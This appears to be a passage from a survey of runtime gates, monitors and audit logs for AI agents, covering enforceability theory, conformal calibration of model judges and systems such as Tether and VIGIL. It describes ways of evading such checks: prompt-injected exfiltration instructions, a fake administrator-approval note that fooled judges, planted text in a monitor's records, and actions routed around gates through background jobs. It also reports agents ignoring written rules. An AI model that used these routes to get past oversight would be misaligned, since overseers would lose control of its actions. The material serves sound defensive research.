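The most direct test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched it, and work began in mid-2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could control real systems, such as energy grids, while a "gatekeeper" enforced mathematical safety guarantees. Its leaders hoped this would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only with such guarantees.

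In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned competition for a team to develop specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

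The agency later dropped its second call for projects on physical systems, but let existing projects finish. On its *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA attributes this to the pace of AI progress, which had disproved the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. In the revised *Safeguarded AI* plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. By then she had replaced Dalrymple as director, and he had become a technical adviser.

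By early December 2026, ARIA had committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It had also set up a call for further proposals and expected to fund a small number of them. ARIA's most prominently featured physical project concerns drug supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models and identified promising uses, which it is now working with companies to test. ARIA's page does not list any physical system that AI already runs under a quantified guarantee.

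Hatfield-Dodds's request for a demonstration has therefore not yet been met. The change of plan is only weak evidence that such guarantees are infeasible, because ARIA gave other reasons for it and stopped funding new physical projects before anyone could find out whether the guarantees were achievable. The change moves the programme towards problems where the world model is mostly software, which Dickson had already accepted as suitable for formal verification. Ammann still plans to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

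## Which rules a runtime gate can enforce

A guarantee that covers only an AI agent's actions does not need a model of the wider world. A gate that checks every action in advance can enforce such a guarantee whatever the AI model proposes, as with the refund limit, so nobody has to understand how the AI model works.

In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) prove a general theorem of this kind without assuming anything about how the model behaves. In their example, an agent tests a client's website for weaknesses. It may send up to 10,000 requests, only to subdomains of example.com and only of two types that read pages without changing them. One page contains a hidden instruction to send the agent's findings to an outside server. If the agent tries, the gate blocks the request because the address is out of scope, whatever the agent's reason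 for sending it.

The theorem holds only if every action passes through the gate and the gate receives a correct description of each one. If the agent has a second network connection that bypasses the gate, the guarantee fails. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes in the rules or secrets that an agent hides in the wording or timing of permitted requests.

### Traces and bad prefixes

A trace is the sequence of actions that take effect. A policy divides all possible traces into permitted and forbidden ones. A bad prefix is the beginning of a trace that is forbidden however it continues. If a policy caps transfers at $1,000 a day, two transfers of $600 on the same day form a bad prefix, because nothing the agent does later can reduce the day's total.

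A policy is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, meaning a finite beginning that nothing later can undo. The term has little to do with danger, so "Never send an email on a Tuesday" is a safety property. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because a customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow. It is a liveness property, meaning that any finite beginning can be continued in a way that satisfies the policy.

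A gate is sound if it lets no forbidden trace through, and transparent if it never alters a permitted one. Achieving both is harder than achieving either alone. A gate that blocks everything is sound for any policy that permits doing nothing, and a gate that allows everything is transparent.

### Why monitors are limited to safety properties

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break the policy. It proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor has to decide from the steps so far. If it allows a violation that a later step could correct, the program may end before that step. And if the monitor doesn't stop a forbidden trace at some finite step, the whole trace gets through.

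The monitor also observes only one trace. Suppose an agent reads a salary file and then emails a colleague to suggest meeting at three o'clock. The email leaks salary information if a different salary would have changed the suggested time, but the trace does not show whether it would have. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of sending nothing after reading a file. That rule prevents leaks by email but also blocks harmless messages.

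Some safety properties are also unenforceable. If a policy says that nobody may wait more than 60 seconds for a printer, a monitor can detect a violation in the 61st second but cannot prevent it, because it cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) gives the exact condition for enforceability by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Every violation must occur through an action that the monitor can prevent. A rule against logging in too soon after a failed attempt meets this requirement because the monitor can refuse the login. An algorithm must also be able to tell whether what has happened so far is permitted, and the policy must permit a system that has not yet done anything.

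### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses edit automata, which are monitors that can suppress an action and insert it later. The monitor holds back the program's actions while reporting to the program that they have succeeded. Once the held actions form a permitted sequence, the monitor carries them all out. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

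A policy may require any program that takes an action to eventually run an audit. This is not a safety property, because the audit may always come later. An edit automaton can still enforce it by holding every action until the program requests the audit. If the program never does, none of its actions take effect, which the policy permits.

The technique works for any policy that permits an endless trace exactly when the trace passes through infinitely many points where stopping would also be permitted. Ligatti and colleagues call these policies renewal properties, and they include every safety property. The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is not a renewal property if there are several files. A program can always open the next file before closing the previous one, so it eventually closes each file but never has all of them closed at once. A monitor that holds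 actions until all the files are closed would hold them forever.

A monitor can't pretend to carry out many real actions. For example, Ligatti and colleagues point out that it can't pretend to have sent an email and then supply the reply. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) face this problem with AI agents in *Kairos*. Their system applies file changes to a private copy and delays network requests whose answers the agent doesn't need, but it has to decide immediately on a request whose answer the agent is waiting for.

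### When nobody can take an action back

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers gates that must decide on each action before it happens and cannot reverse it later. For now, assume that the gate gets a correct answer to every factual question its policy raises. Ray proves that a gate can then be both sound and transparent for a policy exactly when:

- the policy permits at least one trace,
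- it is a safety property, and
- the gate can recognise its good prefixes, meaning the beginnings that can still lead to a permitted trace.

The first condition excludes a policy that forbids everything, even doing nothing, because no gate could comply with it.

To prove that the conditions are sufficient, Ray builds the gate. It checks whether adding each proposed action to the trace so far would give a good prefix, then allows the action if so and blocks it if not. A blocked action has no effect, so the trace remains good. No bad prefix occurs, so for a safety property, no forbidden trace gets through. The gate is also transparent, because every beginning of a permitted trace is a good prefix.

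To prove the converse, suppose a gate is sound and transparent for a policy that is not a safety property. Then some forbidden trace has no bad prefix, so each of its prefixes also begins a permitted trace. At every step, the gate has the same information it would have on a permitted trace, so transparency requires it to allow the action. The gate therefore allows the whole forbidden trace, which contradicts the assumption that it is sound.

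The third condition follows because the gate itself can serve as the recogniser. Given a finite sequence of actions, it allows all of them exactly when the sequence is a good prefix.

Letting the gate make random choices or replace one action with another does not extend enforcement beyond safety properties, although replacing an action may be less disruptive than blocking it.

### Two payment rules

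Suppose a policy caps transfers at $1,000 a day and an agent proposes three transfers.

| Proposed transfer | Total if allowed | Decision | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $400 | Allow | $400 |
| $500 | $900 | Allow | $900 |
| $200 | $1,100 | Block | $900 |

The gate needs only the running total and a trusted clock to determine when a new day starts. A later transfer of $100 would still go through. In Ray's version, the cap applies separately to each recipient, so an agent could send $1,000 to each of ten accounts without breaking the rule. If the company wanted to limit its total losses, the rule would have a specification gap, and the gate would still enforce it exactly as written.

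Now take the policy "every payment is eventually confirmed" and two possible traces:

- The agent pays and later confirms the payment. The policy permits this, so a transparent gate must allow the payment.
- The agent pays and never confirms. The policy forbids this, so a sound gate must prevent it.

When the agent proposes the payment, the two cases are identical, so the gate must treat them the same way. If it allows the payment, it may no longer be able to prevent a violation. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with the permitted trace. Waiting for more evidence does not help, because a missing confirmation could always arrive the next day.

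An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation came. This would work if a manager confirmed payments in advance, but not if the recipient confirmed them only after receiving the money. A 24-hour deadline would make the policy a safety property but, as in the printer example, the gate could not stop the deadline from passing. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks obligations of this sort when the agent's run ends, which can reveal a violation but not prevent it.

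A company can instead choose a related rule that a gate can enforce, such as "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". At most one payment can then be unconfirmed at a time, though it may stay unconfirmed forever. The drawback is that the gate sometimes delays a legitimate second payment.

### Rules that need judgement

Another of Ray's policies forbids emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list. Software can check exactly whether a recipient is on the list, but not whether an email contains personal data. Developers usually use a language model as a judge to give each email a risk score between 0 and 1. The gate blocks any email whose score reaches a threshold.

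The judge can let a violation through (a miss) or stop a legitimate email (a false block). Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces misses but increases false blocks. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics, identifies the rule that gives the fewest false blocks for any tolerated miss rate. This rule blocks the emails whose features are most typical of violations compared with legitimate emails. No other rule using the same information can do better, so further improvement requires better information.

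Ray's experiments show how much a judge's accuracy depends on the information it is given. In one, 23 judges scored 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attacker goals from AgentDojo, a set of tests for AI agents, without information about where each instruction came from. With its threshold set for a miss rate of at most 10%, the judge Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the legitimate requests. Many other judges were about as good at telling the two groups apart, and none was clearly better.

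In another experiment, Ray made 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one call was instructed by the user and the other by untrusted text. A judge given only the call can only guess whether it was authorised. When Ray also supplied the source of each instruction, a 7-billion-parameter model scored the unauthorised call higher in 116 of the 123 pairs.

### What a conformal certificate promises

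Someone still has to choose the threshold. Conformal calibration is a way of choosing it so that the miss rate has a proven limit. Suppose a company has 99 emails that are known to contain personal data and wants to miss at most 5% of such emails:

1. The judge scores all 99 emails, and software sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
2. The company multiplies 99 + 1 by 0.05, which gives 5, and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score.
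3. The gate blocks every new email that scores at least this much.

If the next email with personal data resembles the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It gets through only if it ranks among the five lowest, so the chance of a miss is 5%, though it can be smaller if some scores are equal. The argument holds for any judge, however inaccurate.

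The guarantee is an average over possible sets of examples, so a company with an unlucky set may have a higher miss rate. It also applies only to single emails. If an agent may send 20 emails during a task, keeping the risk for the whole task below 5% by this method requires a limit of 0.25% per email, and therefore at least 399 examples. Ray shows that calibrating on whole tasks avoids dividing the limit by 20, but the example tasks must then resemble future tasks from start to finish.

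The certificate does not limit false blocks, so a gate that blocks everything satisfies any certificate of this kind because it never misses a violation. The method produces such a gate when it has too few violations to calibrate on. A limit of 5% requires at least 19, because with 18 the calculation gives (18 + 1) × 0.05 = 0.95, which is less than one place in the ranking. Ray had 35 violations and calibrated on half of them at a time, so at this limit the gate blocked everything with all 23 judges.

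An average across different kinds of data can hide a high risk in one of them. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, look at the fields of a tool call, such as the recipient and the text of an email. Fields that determine where an action goes made up about 12% of their data. If every violation occurred in those fields, an overall limit of 1% would allow a violation rate of about 8% there. They therefore calibrate each kind of field separately, but this requires enough examples of each. They had at most 22 password-like fields to calibrate on, so they could not have certified a limit below about 4% for those fields.

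The assumption that new cases resemble the examples is called exchangeability. It means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change the probabilities. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) notes that this assumption can fail if someone updates the agent after calibration or if an attacker chooses inputs after seeing the examples.

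Attackers can break the assumption with little skill. Ray added a short note to the text that the judges read, claiming that an administrator had given approval. With a fixed threshold, Gemma's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%, and eight of the eleven judges tested this way clearly got worse. If developers can prove an upper limit on how much an attacker can raise the miss rate, they can compensate by calibrating to a stricter target. Ray's tests show only that the increase can be at least as large as the one measured. The daily cap does not have this weakness, because the gate adds up the amounts without consulting a judge.

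### How blocking changes what the agent does next

Ray gives an example in which records from an agent running without a gate cannot be used to predict how well a gate would work. Two agents each propose two actions, and the judge gives every action the same score. The first action is a violation 20% of the time. If it goes ahead, the second is always harmless. The agents differ only after a block, when agent A proposes something harmless and agent B proposes a new violation half the time.

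Without a gate, the two agents produce identical records. But a gate that must prevent every violation has to block the first action of both agents and the second action of agent B. On average, it stops 0.8 legitimate actions by agent A and 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 by agent B, a difference nobody could have predicted from the records made without the gate.

*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) sets out when data from one way of running a system can still be useful for another. If the change affects only how often each situation arises, analysts can correct for it by giving some old cases more weight, provided the old data already includes every situation that matters. Records from an agent without a gate don't include what it does after a block, so analysts have no such cases to reweight.

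Ray also ran a real agent on 389 combinations of tasks and attacks, with and without a gate. With one gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent, but five succeeded only when it was present. With a gate that blocked far fewer actions, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking led the agent into different attacks. Some of them may be due to chance, since 45 attacks succeeded in one run without a gate and 38 in another run of the same combinations.

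Recalibrating on new data collected with the gate in place may not be enough, because it changes the threshold, which may change the agent's behaviour again. Lenders have a similar problem, because their rule for granting loans affects who borrows and therefore which defaults they later observe. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies guarantees for a rule that has reached equilibrium with the data it produces. Its result depends on a limit to how much the data change when the rule changes, and someone would have to establish that limit for an AI agent.

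### Policies that no program can fully analyse

A company with hundreds of rules might want a tool that finds any rule that can never block anything, since such a rule is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no tool can always do this if the rule language includes two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so someone could write a rule that blocks an action only when the simulated program finishes. To check whether such rules can ever block anything, the tool would have to solve Turing's halting problem.

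A gate can still enforce such a rule because it only has to run one step of the simulation per action. The tool's job is harder because it must consider every possible sequence of actions.

Ray also describes a simpler language that a tool can analyse completely. Its counters only go up, and rules may compare them only with fixed numbers. This is enough to express spending caps, rate limits and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. Once a total passes its cap, the exact amount no longer matters, so the tool has a finite number of cases to check. If a cap applies separately to each recipient, checking one recipient is enough. The analysis problem is in PSPACE, so the memory required grows at most polynomially with the size of the rules, although the running time may grow exponentially.

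Small additions to this language can make complete analysis impossible again. If rules can compare two rising totals, such as money received and money spent, the difference between them behaves like a counter that can go up and down.

Basin and colleagues ask whether a program can determine if a monitor could enforce a given policy. For policies that need only a fixed amount of memory, a program can, and the problem is in PSPACE. No program can do so for every policy that needs a stack, an unlimited list in which the last item added is the first removed. One such policy requires a system, after a failure, to undo all its earlier steps in reverse order before doing anything else. Basin and colleagues showed by hand that a monitor can enforce this policy if it can prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them, because a second failure may occur while the system is still undoing its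 steps.

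## Runtime gates on AI agents: how they are built and how well they work

Ray's theorem assumes that a gate gets correct facts about every action. Whoever builds the gate has to supply those facts, which is difficult when an agent types commands into a terminal. A command that starts a script may read, change or send almost any file, and the text of the command often doesn't show this. Running the command would reveal its effects, but by then it might have deleted a file or sent a secret.

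*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate from Google DeepMind that first runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system.

### A report that becomes sensitive

Suppose an agent works with two files, an inventory that must not leave the company and a harmless status report. The agent may read the inventory, and it may upload the report to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It proposes three commands:

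| Step | Command | Decision | Report's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | Allow | Public |
| 2 | Copy the inventory over the report | Allow | Sensitive |
| 3 | Upload the report | Block | Sensitive |

Steps 1 and 3 are identical commands, so a gate that judged each command separately would have to block the harmless upload or allow the leak. Tether can treat the two steps differently because it labels every file and updates the labels as data moves. Its rule is that only public files may go to GitHub.

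Each command goes through the following stages:

1. Tether runs the command on a temporary layer above the real file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go only into the layer.
2. A tracing tool records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or contact another computer. A proxy holds every outgoing network request.
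3. Software translates the system calls into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "copy", "delete" and "upload".
4. A monitor written in Lean checks each abstract action against the labels and the rules.
5. Tether releases a network request only if the policy permits everything the command has done so far. It saves the file changes once the policy has approved the whole command, and otherwise throws them away.

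This is a practical form of holding actions back, as edit automata do.

### How labels follow the data

In the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested, a label has two parts. The first rates confidentiality, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. The second is either Trusted or Untrusted. When a program combines several files, the result gets the strictest value for each part. For example, combining a Sensitive, Trusted file with a Public, Untrusted one produces a Sensitive, Untrusted file.

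The agent's working memory has a label too. If a command prints a Sensitive file where the model can read it, the memory becomes Sensitive, and so does anything the agent writes afterwards. In step 2 the data went straight from one file to another without the model reading it, so the memory stays Public and the agent can still upload other public files.

Labels persist through any number of copies. Sistla and colleagues compare this with Dogwood, Amazon's language for rules about past actions, which keeps a log of events but no labels. A Dogwood rule can block the upload of a file copied from the inventory. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then to the report, the company needs a second rule, and it needs a third if there are three copies. A single rule against uploading anything written after someone read the inventory would block the upload however many copies the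 agent made, but it would also block a report copied from a public template.

System calls don't show which data ended up where, so Tether over-approximates. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a data flow from the first to the second, even if the program wrote something unrelated.

### What Lean proves and what it assumes

Some of the theorems are about the policy language in general. For instance, adding a permissive rule never cancels another rule's refusal, the order of the rules makes no difference, and a blocked action changes no labels.

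The others concern the policy used in the tests, which has 24 rules and long lists of exceptions. Sistla and colleagues set seven requirements for it. One is that Secret data never enters the agent's memory if none was there at the start. Another is that an agent that has seen Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data cannot gain administrator rights. An AI model wrote the proofs, which cover action sequences of any length, and Lean checked them. A reviewer can read the seven requirements instead of working out how 24 rules interact, although the requirements may leave something out.

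All these theorems are about abstract actions. The trusted base includes the operating system, the tracing tool, the temporary layer, the proxy, the translation from system calls, and Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime. If the translation missed the copy in step 2, the report would keep its Public label and the verified monitor would allow the leak.

The team therefore tested the translation in two ways. It ran random chains of file operations with known labels through many different operating system mechanisms and compared Tether's labels with the known ones. It also had a model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, try to bypass the gate in ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as the team repaired gaps in the tracing, but another attacker might find other gaps.

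### Results, and what "in scope" leaves out

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest (system administration) and LinuxArena (software engineering). For comparison, they gave the same runs to Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command. They tested Auto Mode with its default rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

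| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks caught | False alarms | LinuxArena: attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode | 173 of 199 | 35.3% | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

Tether caught every attack, while Auto Mode missed some that were hidden in scripts. But on LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy missed only two attacks and raised about a third as many false alarms as Tether.

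The false-alarm rates may be higher on new tasks, because the team refined its security policy by trying it on benchmark runs. The benchmarks come without a policy, so the team wrote one with a model's help. The team set the labels for each task from the description of the legitimate work, without using information about the attack. The runs were recordings, so the tests could not show whether an agent would try something else after a block, as agents did in Ray's experiments.

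The 344 attacks were all "in scope", meaning that every action ran in the foreground and that Tether could trace it and had a model of its effects. They did not include database work or programs that keep running after the command ends. Tether can block both outright, but blocking database work would also stop an honest agent whose task needs it.

It also leaves out harmful acts that break no data-flow rule. An agent with permission to edit a program can deliberately add a flaw to it. The agent changes the right file and sends no data anywhere, so checking labels would not detect the flaw. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of trajectories in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena needed a judgement about content. They suggest having a trusted model make that judgement, in which case the guarantee would depend on an oracle.

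### Actions that never reach the gate

Tether works at the level of system calls because agents can act in many ways that a simpler gate would miss. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and work out which of them a gate covers from each of seven positions:

- A gateway on the network between the agent and its tools gets the whole request, including the tool's name and all its arguments. The simplest version covers one route of the 15.
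- A permission check inside the agent's own software covers five.
- A monitor in the core of the operating system could cover 13. It gets the least information, such as the name of an opened file, with no indication of which tool or task was responsible.

Five routes bypass a gate placed anywhere outside the operating system's kernel. They include background programs and jobs that the agent schedules to run later. Adding a gateway to a permission check therefore gives the gate more information about some actions but doesn't close these routes.

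Toyoda and colleagues also ran 15 test actions, covering four of the routes, against real products. With a permission check and a gateway both in place, eight of the 15 took effect without any check. ActPlane, a monitor in the operating system's core, also missed eight, including all seven tool calls, because its developers had not connected it to every event it could in principle observe. These figures count an action as checked if it passed through a gate, even if the gate made the wrong decision.

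Proofs about gates normally assume that this problem is solved. *Trident* (2026) proves that its agent can never execute a call that a fixed policy does not authorize, under much the same assumptions as the theorem by David and colleagues. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, likewise says its commercial gate covers the tool traffic customers route through its gateway.

A gate can also lack the history it needs to judge an action. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains how customers can write Dogwood rules that depend on what an agent did earlier, such as allowing a share sale only if someone approved it within the past hour. The history covers one session and at most 24 hours, and each new session starts with an empty history. The calling software chooses the session's identifier, so if a company wrote its $1,000 daily cap this way, software that opened ten sessions could send $10,000 in a day. AWS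 warns that such limits apply within a session, so a company that needs an overall cap has to track the total elsewhere.

### Rules about the order of steps

Many rules for agents restrict the order of actions, so a sequence of steps that each look harmless can break them. Li and colleagues' system, VIGIL, takes such rules from the documentation of skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that people add to an agent.

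In one recorded run, an agent processed video from a car's dashboard camera. It estimated the camera's motion, used the estimate to pick out moving objects, and passed the result on for planning the car's route. The rules required the agent to validate each intermediate result before another step used it, but the agent validated only the final result. An error in the motion estimate could therefore have gone unnoticed.

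VIGIL handles this in three steps. Software turns the run into a list of events with their inputs and outputs. A language model translates the documentation into formal rules, such as "every use of x comes after a validation of the same x". An SMT solver then looks for a contradiction between the events and each rule. If it finds one, it identifies the step responsible, which VIGIL can block before it takes effect. The solver takes 0.27 seconds on average. Translating the rules takes another four seconds, but a company could do that only once for each skill.

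On 152 hand-labelled runs, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations and wrongly flagged eight of 80 harmless runs. Claude Opus 4.6, given each whole run and its rules, caught 48 violations and wrongly flagged five harmless runs. The advantage of VIGIL's solver seems limited to rules about the order of actions. On AgentDojo, where a single action usually reveals the attack, VIGIL caught 298 attacks with 35 false alarms, and Claude caught 297 with 34.

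VIGIL's errors came from how it recorded the agent's actions and how the model interpreted the documentation. In one case, a script created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. VIGIL missed the violation because it recorded only that the agent had run a script. Tether would at least have traced the script's file operations. In another case, VIGIL wrongly objected when the agent moved one appointment. The documentation restricted only bulk changes to a calendar, but the model left out the word "bulk".

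The record may also lack the facts that a rule depends on. An agent might share a file that is marked confidential in a company directory but nowhere in the conversation. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) proposes giving the gate a model of the organisation that includes the attributes of its people and files. The gate could then decide such cases, as long as someone kept the model up to date.

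### Rules that nobody wrote

Li and colleagues also tried VIGIL on 216 runs with published skills, replacing outside services with harmless stand-ins. It raised 44 alerts, and they confirmed 34 as violations. In some of these runs the agent ignored a written rule, for example by overwriting a file despite a Microsoft skill's instruction never to do so.

Other cases arose from gaps in the documentation. An NVIDIA skill set no limit on retries, so the agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. In a set of 15 testing skills from Trail of Bits, two tools needed their memory limits switched off when used with a third, but no document included this rule. The researchers wrote it themselves, using a warning in the third tool's manual. VIGIL could find the violation only after someone had noticed the gap and the rule had been added.

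### Approvals that nobody recorded

A natural rule for agents is that they take no irreversible action without approval. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested five general rules of this kind, covering actions such as deleting data, making payments and sending information out. They tested the rules on runs that benchmark developers had already published, using MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against rules about time and order.

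The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 attacks in a collection called STAC and 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks in AgentDojo. They also flagged 29.3% of the harmless AgentDojo runs, which is far too many for a gate that blocks actions. These false alarms came from the format of AgentDojo, not the logic of the rules. The user gives a single instruction at the start, so the agent cannot ask for approval later, and the rules flagged any action they listed as risky. In τ-bench, a benchmark where agents talk with customers, the customer gave permission before the change in 52.5% of runs. Rules about approval would make more sense there, but τ-bench contains no attacks to detect.

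A more specific rule worked better for banking. It flagged a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's records. Compared with flagging every transfer, this reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, although there were only 25 such runs. It also caught fewer of the successful attacks, 70% instead of 79%.

The rule relies on the gate's record of past events, and attackers can write to part of that record. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line of text in the material the monitor read, the monitor accepted the attacker as a known recipient in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to accept a name only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. This stopped the attack completely and left the other results unchanged, but an attacker who controlled the bank's own lookup tool could still succeed. The two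 versions of the rule gave identical verdicts in runs without planted text, so a developer who tested only with ordinary data would have missed the weakness.

### When blocking helps the agent

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found a case where a gate made an agent safer and also helped it complete more tasks, although people often expect gates to make agents less useful. The agent handled simulated airline customer service. It received the company's policy as text, but the booking software didn't enforce it. If the agent cancelled a ticket that the policy didn't allow it to cancel, the software carried out the cancellation and reported no error. With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, 78% of the failures were silent in this way.

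Reddy and colleagues added four short programs that read the booking database before any change, much like the gate in Koomullil's pilot. One of them checks whether a booking qualifies for cancellation. If a change would break a rule, the program blocks it and gives the agent the reason. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave nearly the same gain. With GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, and the true gain could be close to zero.

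In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents without the gates handled the task correctly at most once in 16 attempts, while agents with the gates did so every time, because the cancellation check relies on the database instead of what the customer says.

The four programs differed in accuracy. All 161 of the cancellation check's refusals were correct, but 40 of the baggage check's 42 refusals were wrong, blocking changes that the policy allowed. Both checks are deterministic, so the baggage check made the same error each time. Reddy and colleagues wrote the checks and tested them on the same 50 tasks, so other tasks might expose more mistakes.

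Blocking a bad action also doesn't lead the agent to a good one. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. If a check crashes, the system lets the action through. This avoids needless blocks, but the guarantee holds only while the checks work. A gate meant to stop attackers would normally block the action if a check crashed.

The gains depend on how permissive the underlying software is. In a simulated shop whose software already rejected forbidden changes, similar checks made no clear difference: 37 of 64 attempts succeeded with them and 40 without. A company that controls its own booking software could put the rules there, where they would also apply to human staff.

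### The cost of false alarms

Tether raised 74 false alarms in 1,590 harmless runs. In 50 of them, the agent had edited a protected file that its task did not mention, and in seven it had contacted an outside computer that the task did not list. Sistla and colleagues consider these refusals correct under the policy. The other 17 came from over-approximation. A command that searches the whole disk for a word opens every file, including secret ones. Their contents may never reach the model, but Tether has to treat them as if they had, so it blocks what the agent does next.

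Even a low false-alarm rate matters if attacks are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 is an attack and Tether catches it. At the measured rate of 4.7%, it would also stop about 46 of the 999 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in 47 would be real. More precise tracing would reduce false alarms. Sistla and colleagues also suggest that Tether could ask the user instead of refusing, but users would then have to answer about 46 needless questions for every attack and still recognise the attack.

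## Tamper-evident logs and signed records

A gate can stop an action before it takes effect, but an investigator looking into a customer's complaint about a refund six months later has to rely on the company's records, which someone may have changed. A tamper-evident log lets others detect later edits, deletions or reordering. The cryptography behind such logs is decades old, and in 2026 several groups adapted it to AI agents, which may take thousands of actions in a single task.

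### Canonical encoding and hash chains

Suppose an agent handles a refund in eight steps, and the log gets one entry for each:

1. Open the customer's order.
2. Read the refund policy.
3. Ask a manager for approval.
4. Receive the approval.
5. Refund $40.
6. Email the customer.
7. Update the accounts.
8. Close the case.

The software needs one fixed way to write each entry before it can compute digests. One program might store the refund as `{"order": 7, "refund": 40}` and another as `{"refund": 40.0, "order": 7}`. These mean the same thing but have different digests, so an honest log could fail its own check. A canonical encoding prevents this by fixing the field order and number format.

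A hash chain then ties the entries together. If H is the hash function, eᵢ is entry number i and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, each link covers the new entry and the previous link:

`hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)`

If someone later changes the refund in entry 5 to $400, the stored h₅ no longer matches the entry. Correcting h₅ breaks h₆, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who can change the whole file can recompute every link, so the chain protects the log only if an auditor already knows the original h₈.

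The chain also makes it awkward to check a single entry. To connect entry 5 to h₈, the customer would need entries 6, 7 and 8 as well. In a log of a million entries, the customer could need most of the log, including other customers' data.

### A tree with eight entries

A Merkle tree solves this by combining digests in pairs. Here d1 to d8 are the digests of the eight entries, and every value above them is the hash of the two values below it:

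```
                  root
            /              \
        d1234              d5678
       /     \            /     \
     d12     d34        d56     d78
     / \     / \        / \     / \
   d1  d2  d3  d4     d5  d6  d7  d8
```

Suppose the customer already knows the root and wants to check that entry 5 is in the log. The company sends the entry with three digests: d6, d78 and d1234. The customer then computes:

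1. d5, from the entry itself
2. d56 = H(d5 ‖ d6)
3. d5678 = H(d56 ‖ d78)
4. H(d1234 ‖ d5678), which should equal the root

The three digests form an inclusion proof. Each is 32 bytes, so the proof is 96 bytes. Doubling the log adds one digest. A log of a million entries needs 20 digests, or 640 bytes, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports a measured proof size of 448 bytes, or 14 digests, for a log of 10,000 agent actions.

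Auditors also want to know that a log has only grown since they last saw it. Suppose an auditor noted the root H(d1234 ‖ d56) after six entries. When the log has eight entries, the company sends d1234, d56 and d78. The auditor rebuilds the old root from the first two digests and the new root, H(d1234 ‖ H(d56 ‖ d78)), from all three. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged. The three digests form a consistency proof, which also stays short as the log grows.

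Small mistakes in the construction can weaken these proofs. If the number of entries is odd, some programs repeat the last digest to complete a pair. A log with entries a, b and c then has the same root as a log with a, b, c and c. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) removes the ambiguity by signing the number of entries together with the root.

### Signed roots and outside witnesses

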